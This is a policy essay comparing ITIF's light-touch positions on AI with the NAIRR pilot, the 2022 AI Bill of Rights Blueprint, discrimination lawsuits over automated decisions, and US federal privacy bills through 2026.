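If the NAIRR went ahead, the two groups also wanted independent reviewers to assess each project's possible social effects before it received access. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, already required researchers to address the social impact of their work, and the groups regarded this as the minimum.

Omaar and Castro opposed extra ethics requirements that applied only to AI research. In their view, the NAIRR's job was to supply tools, and it could support ethical research by offering representative data, removing barriers for underrepresented groups and keeping its systems secure. Questions about how to conduct research arise in every field, so they thought NSF should answer them for all fields.

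NSF already had general rules under a 2007 law, which directed it to make the institutions it funds train students and postdoctoral researchers in responsible conduct. Omaar and Castro acknowledged that these rules worked poorly. In a 2017 review by NSF's inspector general, 30 percent of the institutions reviewed had no formal training plan when investigators first contacted them. Omaar and Castro concluded that NSF should fix the general system before writing special rules for AI.

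Their argument works well for concerns common to all research, such as honesty and data handling, but less well for dangers specific to one technology. Omaar and Castro mentioned gene editing as another field where integrity depends on general research practices, but the National Institutes of Health also requires the institutions it funds to follow biosafety guidelines for work with recombinant DNA. Those guidelines are a precedent for rules that apply to one kind of research.

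However, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society conceded that ethical conditions on access would do little to prevent harm once someone uses a model elsewhere. A short review might stop an obviously harmful project, but most of the protection would have to come from rules on how people use AI.

### What the government built

In its final report, delivered in January 2023, the NAIRR Task Force (2023) called the resource "a foundational investment" and promised in the title to "democratize" American AI. Omaar and Castro had urged the task force to treat wider access as a means to more research, not as an end in itself.

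NSF runs the pilot with other federal agencies and private partners. In its first 18 months, the pilot connected more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states to computing and other resources, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). By September 2026, it had supported over 800 research projects, NSF announced when it set up a permanent operations center.

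The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations center with a supercomputing center at the University of Texas. The operations center has $35 million over five years, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). Its staff will run the NAIRR's website, coordinate the organizations that supply compute, and train users. But NSF does not fund it to buy the main computers or hold competitions for new ones, and an NSF office oversees its work. The Center for Data Innovation had proposed nearly the opposite, a corporation that would decide where the money went but run no computers.

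An independent corporation might have protected the NAIRR from policy changes at NSF, but not from Congress. In July 2025, Congress canceled $1.1 billion in funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which the Center had used as its model. The next month, the corporation announced that it would close.

In August 2026, NSF launched a $100 million program of state and regional hubs, the nearest equivalent to the Center's local systems. As in the Center's proposal, universities can work with companies and with state and local governments. NSF will support ten hubs at first (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*), so each would get about $10 million if the money were split evenly.

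NSF did not adopt the Center's distinction between innovation and competitiveness. It describes the NAIRR as a partnership to advance both, without saying which takes priority when they conflict. The CREATE AI Act, a 2025 bill to establish the NAIRR in law, has no equivalent of the Center's vouchers for companies. Small businesses would qualify under the bill only if they had federal research funding, according to congress.wiki's *CREATE AI Act of 2025*.

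The pilot allocates time mainly on merit. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if reviewers approve a project that needs more time than its chosen machine has available, staff move it to other machines where possible. Allocating on merit rewards good proposals, but it does not by itself direct compute to the places that have the least. The pilot's reach across 48 states doesn't show that compute is going to those places either, since a state can have one small project or a hundred large ones.

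Funding still appears to be well below what the Center wanted. NSF's office for research computing made about $249 million in awards in fiscal 2025, according to NSF (2026), around half of the $500 million a year that Omaar had requested. The two figures aren't fully comparable, and the lower one excludes a large new computing facility funded from a separate NSF construction account. Even so, the gap is large, especially after several years of inflation. Three Stanford research groups, CRFM, RegLab and HAI, have also urged the government to fund the NAIRR because the high cost of compute holds back academics and startups.

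It is harder to tell whether the shortage has shrunk. NSF's total of 800 projects does not show how much compute each one received or how many applicants received none. Omaar could measure the gap in 2020 because XSEDE kept figures for the computing time researchers requested and the time available.

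## The AI Bill of Rights: new protections or existing law

ITIF opposed special ethics rules for AI research because it thought general research rules should cover every field. It took much the same view of AI in hiring, lending and policing. When OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, Castro replied that existing law protected Americans, so they needed no new rules aimed only at algorithms. Four years earlier, the Center had published ITIF's plan for dealing with harmful algorithms.

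### Algorithmic accountability

In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, New and Castro (2018) wanted regulators to hold operators responsible for the harm their algorithms cause. An operator is whoever puts an algorithm to use, such as a company that screens job applicants with it. A developer who only publishes an algorithm is not an operator, because a biased algorithm harms nobody until someone uses it.

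As Omaar summarized the standard in 2022, a regulator would ask whether anyone suffered an injury, whether the operator had adequate controls to verify that the algorithm worked as intended, and whether the operator corrected the harm. A control can be as simple as a bank sending a payment to an employee for review, instead of blocking it, when its software is only 80 percent sure the payment is fraudulent. Bias tests and error analysis can then reveal unintended harm.

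The penalty depends on the answers. An operator that broke the law, caused serious harm and had no controls would face heavy sanctions. One that took every reasonable precaution might face none if the regulator judged that the algorithm's benefits outweighed the harm.

New and Castro preferred this to making companies publish their code. They thought publication would reveal little about systems that even developers struggle to interpret, and would help people game those systems. They also opposed a single regulator for all algorithms. Harm in consumer finance is very different from harm in health care, so they wanted the existing agency in each sector to regulate AI there, with more technical staff.

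The drawback is that regulators would mostly act after someone got hurt. Stapp (2018), in *Whither Algorithmic Accountability?*, praised the framework but suggested that regulators and industry also consider good practice in advance. Stapp thought mandatory error analysis or similar checks might be necessary when a decision is important and the algorithm is complex.

New and Castro accepted some advance rules for government use of algorithms. A court system loses little when a flawed algorithm wrongly denies someone parole, so it has less reason than a bank to fix the algorithm. They thought lawmakers could reasonably require public agencies to assess an algorithm's impact before using it for decisions such as who receives welfare benefits. They also saw a good case for open-sourcing algorithms that influence judges' decisions.

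### The 2020 guidance

The Trump administration's instructions to regulators were close to ITIF's view. Russell Vought (2020), then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* to avoid a "precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard." The memo fulfilled one of the tasks in the executive order that launched the American AI Initiative.

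Agencies had to compare the risks of an AI system with those of whatever it would replace. If AI reduced the risk, any rules should presumably permit it. An agency could also decide that existing regulation was sufficient and do nothing, or use guidance, pilot programs or waivers instead of new rules. Omaar counted the memo as part of the light-touch approach that the 2022 report card praised, and saw OSTP's work on an AI bill of rights as one sign that President Biden was abandoning that approach.

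Vought's memo addressed harm by including fairness, disclosure and safety among its ten principles and by allowing narrow rules for specific risks. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* described the memo as reasoned and nuanced, but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation.

Comparing AI with the alternative is sensible, since blocking a flawed algorithm may leave a worse human process in place, but it does little to establish what a company owes the individual. A person wrongly refused a loan gains nothing from learning that the bank now makes fewer mistakes overall. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) describe the competing view, in which everyone has certain minimum protections whatever the average level of risk, and warn against relying on either approach alone. Mulligan had worked on AI policy at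 OSTP under Biden.

### OSTP's case

In an October 2021 article, a year before the Blueprint appeared, OSTP director Eric Lander and deputy director Alondra Nelson argued for new protections. They cited hiring tools that reject qualified people for being unlike a company's current staff, mortgage algorithms that pick up race and poverty from zip codes, and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition.

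Lander and Nelson thought many of these failures were unintentional. Developers use data that leave out part of the population, audit their systems poorly, and face competitors who may be taking the same shortcuts. They argued that the country should no more accept this from makers of AI than it does from makers of drugs or cars.

They also wanted people to know when AI influences a decision about their civil rights. This is the most convincing part of their case, because existing law does little for someone who doesn't know there is anything to challenge. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether software made the decision, let alone whether it rejected other people of the same race or age more often.

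The Blueprint turned these ideas into five principles:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should test systems before releasing them and monitor them afterward.
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination.** Designers and users should check whether a system treats some groups unfairly.
- **Data privacy.** Systems should collect only the data they need, and people should have a say in how others use their data.
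- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a decision that affects them.
- **Human alternatives.** Where appropriate, people should be able to opt out, and to reach a person who can fix mistakes.

Some of the harms behind the principles were well documented. Lander and Nelson, for example, mentioned algorithms that understated kidney disease in Black patients. A common formula rated these patients' kidneys as healthier than those of other patients with the same test results, which delayed their eligibility for transplants. In December 2022, the national transplant network told hospitals to find the affected patients and correct their waiting times. The harm was serious, but the formula was simple arithmetic rather than AI, and a specialist medical body dealt with it, much as ITIF would have wanted.

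### Castro's reply

In *White House AI Bill of Rights Is All Wrong*, Castro called the document "an insult to both AI and the Bill of Rights." He argued that laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance apply whether or not a business uses AI. He accused OSTP of vastly overstating the risks and vilifying the technology. He wrote that this would make it harder to compete with China and discourage graduates from entering a field that senior officials had labeled dangerous. He thought the administration would help people more by pushing Congress to vote on a data protection law.

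Business groups objected to the Blueprint for different reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) complained mainly that OSTP had consulted too little, defined "automated system" too broadly, and called for outside audits before anyone had agreed on standards for them. The complaint about consultation has some basis, since OSTP's only formal request for comments dealt with biometrics, though Lander and Nelson had also invited anyone to email them. The Chamber wanted to keep data privacy separate from AI, whereas Castro offered a privacy law as the better answer.

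Other critics thought the Blueprint lacked enforcement power. Castro also pointed out that it was non-binding, which weakens his warning about China, because non-binding guidelines could hurt American companies only by changing opinion or leading to later rules.

### Does existing law already apply?

Castro was right that existing law already applied to AI. New and Castro had cited credit law, which requires lenders to explain why they turned someone down. A lender that can't give a reason for its algorithm's decision has broken that law. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit, brought under existing law, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

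Discrimination cases are harder when software doesn't use race or age directly. Plaintiffs then often rely on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. In the review, Stapp expected this rule to cover algorithms in sectors such as housing and finance.

Two lawsuits suggest that existing law can apply to automated decisions. In one, Mary Louis, a Black renter with a housing voucher, sued the screening company SafeRent after a landlord rejected her application over a low score. She and other plaintiffs alleged that the score relied on credit history and ignored vouchers, which would have paid much of the rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted limits on how it scores people with vouchers.

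In the other case, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening software had helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. A federal judge let much of the case proceed in 2024, reasoning that Workday might be acting as the employers' agent. The next year, the judge allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

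Both plaintiffs sued the software's supplier, while New and Castro wanted regulators to focus on operators. Existing law may therefore reach further than ITIF's standard, which would support Castro's claim but weaken the case for the standard.

New and Castro also expected the market to prevent much of this bias. They wrote that if one company found racial bias in its hiring software and shared that finding, no other company would buy the software. But someone has to measure the bias first, and the buyer may have little reason to. A landlord with several good applicants, for example, loses almost nothing by wrongly rejecting one.

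New and Castro had recognized a version of this problem in 2018. They described a job site whose advertising algorithm ignores race but uses zip codes, and so favors one race without obviously breaking any law. They conceded that businesses have no strong profit motive to look for such harm. Castro's 2022 statement did not mention this gap. Brookings' *Bridging the gaps* proposed a middle course in which Congress would strengthen anti-discrimination law for automated decisions but keep existing laws and agencies.

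Existing protection against surveillance is weaker. Castro cited the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable government intrusion. But the amendment does not stop private employers or landlords from monitoring people, and Lander and Nelson were concerned about surveillance at home and at work. Some state laws partly fill this gap. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans.

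Existing law can be slow to provide a remedy, even against the police. Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024, paying $300,000 and agreeing that police would not arrest people based solely on facial recognition. Existing law gave Williams a remedy, but a rule against such arrests would have helped him more than compensation four years later.

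Existing law also depends on who enforces it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The statutes remained and private plaintiffs could still sue, but applicants lost federal help with the kind of claim that best fits algorithmic bias. A non-binding Blueprint could not have prevented this. New rights that individuals could enforce in court would have been more durable, but ITIF has opposed private lawsuits in privacy law and preferred enforcement by federal and state authorities.

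### Risk, talent and China

Castro's charge that OSTP vilified AI relies on a phrase from the Blueprint, "among the great challenges posed to democracy." In the Blueprint, the phrase refers only to uses of technology, data and automated systems that threaten people's rights. The introduction goes on to praise other uses, such as forecasting storms and detecting disease. Lander and Nelson had likewise begun with beneficial uses, citing translation software and algorithms that identify cancer.

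It is harder to say whether OSTP exaggerated the risks. Lander and Nelson gave examples but no rates, so readers couldn't tell how common the harms were or whether human decision-makers did worse. Vought's memo was better because it required such a comparison. But Castro's statement contained no figures either, and he needed some estimate of the risks to support his claim that OSTP had "vastly" overstated them.

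The prediction about graduates has little support. Undergraduate enrollment in computing kept growing for about two years after the Blueprint and fell in 2025. By then, entry-level programming jobs had become scarcer and the administration that wrote the document had left office. The job market is a much more likely cause of the decline. Warnings about AI also don't seem to drive people away from building it. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction, and their companies kept growing rapidly.

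American AI development was not visibly harmed either. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint, and the United States kept its lead. American companies might have done slightly better without the Blueprint, but any effect was too small to detect amid the investment that followed ChatGPT.

### A privacy law instead

Castro's call for a data protection law seems at odds with ITIF's earlier advice. New's 2018 strategy for the Center for Data Innovation urged Congress to reject broad opt-in requirements, data erasure and data minimization (collecting only the data needed for a particular purpose). New considered data a crucial input for AI and wanted the government to encourage companies to collect it.

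ITIF's *Create a National Privacy Framework* (2019) called for a national privacy law that would override state laws and establish basic consumer rights. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce it. But the law would not require data minimization or universal opt-in, and it would not give individuals a right to deletion or a right to sue.

By October 2022, the leading candidate for a federal privacy law was the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. A House committee had approved it by 53 votes to 2 in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). The bill contained much that ITIF had rejected. In *Review of the Proposed “American Data Privacy and Protection Act,” Part 2*, Castro (2022) welcomed its right to delete data and its opt-in rule for sensitive information, but still objected to data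 minimization and private lawsuits.

In September, Castro called the bill "an important compromise" in ITIF's *No State Should Stand in the Way of Privacy Protections* (2022). ITIF had estimated that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, which helps explain why it would accept provisions it disliked in exchange for a national standard. Castro's position in October is therefore consistent with what he had said that summer, but not with the Center's 2018 advice, because ITIF had changed its mind about deletion.

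The bill would also have required the largest firms to assess their algorithms for civil rights violations, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act*. Castro's June review noted that these firms would report to the FTC every year, and mocked only the idea of singling out companies "that use algorithms," since every organization with a computer does. In October, he wrote that Americans did not need new rules "focused exclusively" on protecting their civil liberties from algorithms. The two positions are consistent because he wrote "exclusively," but the bill he wanted Congress to vote on would have made part of the Blueprint's program law.

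This makes his claim about privacy law the most persuasive part of the statement. A binding law with those assessments would have done more than voluntary guidelines. However, OSTP could publish the Blueprint on its own authority, while the bill needed Congress and never reached a vote in the full House. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had raised concerns about its effect on California's stronger protections. The benefit would also have depended on the final law's contents. The version ITIF wanted in 2019 would have done little for a renter whose unfair score came from accurate, lawfully collected data.

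### What became of the Blueprint

The Blueprint's main influence was on the government's own use of AI. In 2023, OMB drew on it in drafting rules for federal agencies. In its *Comments on OMB-2023-0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023), CDT welcomed the draft's inclusion of impact assessments and human consideration. Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint, said in a statement from the Center for American Progress that the administration had "turned that blueprint into a foundation." OMB issued the final rules in March 2024.

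The rules applied to particular uses of AI, such as helping to decide who receives benefits, rather than to AI models in general. Mulligan and Bamberger regard this as a major improvement because the same model can be harmless in one office and damaging in another. ITIF had similarly called AI a tool and asked regulators to focus on its applications. The rules also resembled the impact assessments that New and Castro had proposed for public agencies in 2018. The part of OSTP's program that became binding was therefore fairly close to what ITIF had already accepted.

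President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and OMB replaced the agency rules that April. The administration rejected the Blueprint's approach to discrimination, and the new rules dropped much of the earlier language on equity. But they kept some of the Blueprint's procedures, requiring agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects, and give people human oversight and a way to appeal.

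ITIF kept asking for a national privacy law. Johnson (2024), in *How to Improve the American Privacy Rights Act*, told Congress to remove data minimization from that year's bill. ITIF's *Comments Before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce Regarding Data Privacy* (April 2025) pointed out that several states had passed their own laws while Congress delayed, and that many more would probably follow.

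A year later, House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, and Castro said in an ITIF statement (2026) that it "reflects the right approach to federal privacy." The bill includes data minimization requirements and a right to deletion, according to Mayer Brown's *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026). Castro's short statement mentioned neither. The bill would also broadly override state privacy laws, as ITIF has wanted since 2019. In *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (2026), Kerry thought the bill deepened divisions on key issues and made the necessary bipartisan agreement harder to reach.

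ITIF had softened its language on AI itself by November 2026, when it called for "sensible safeguards." That phrase leaves more room for new rules than Castro's 2022 statement did, although algorithmic accountability would also count as a safeguard.
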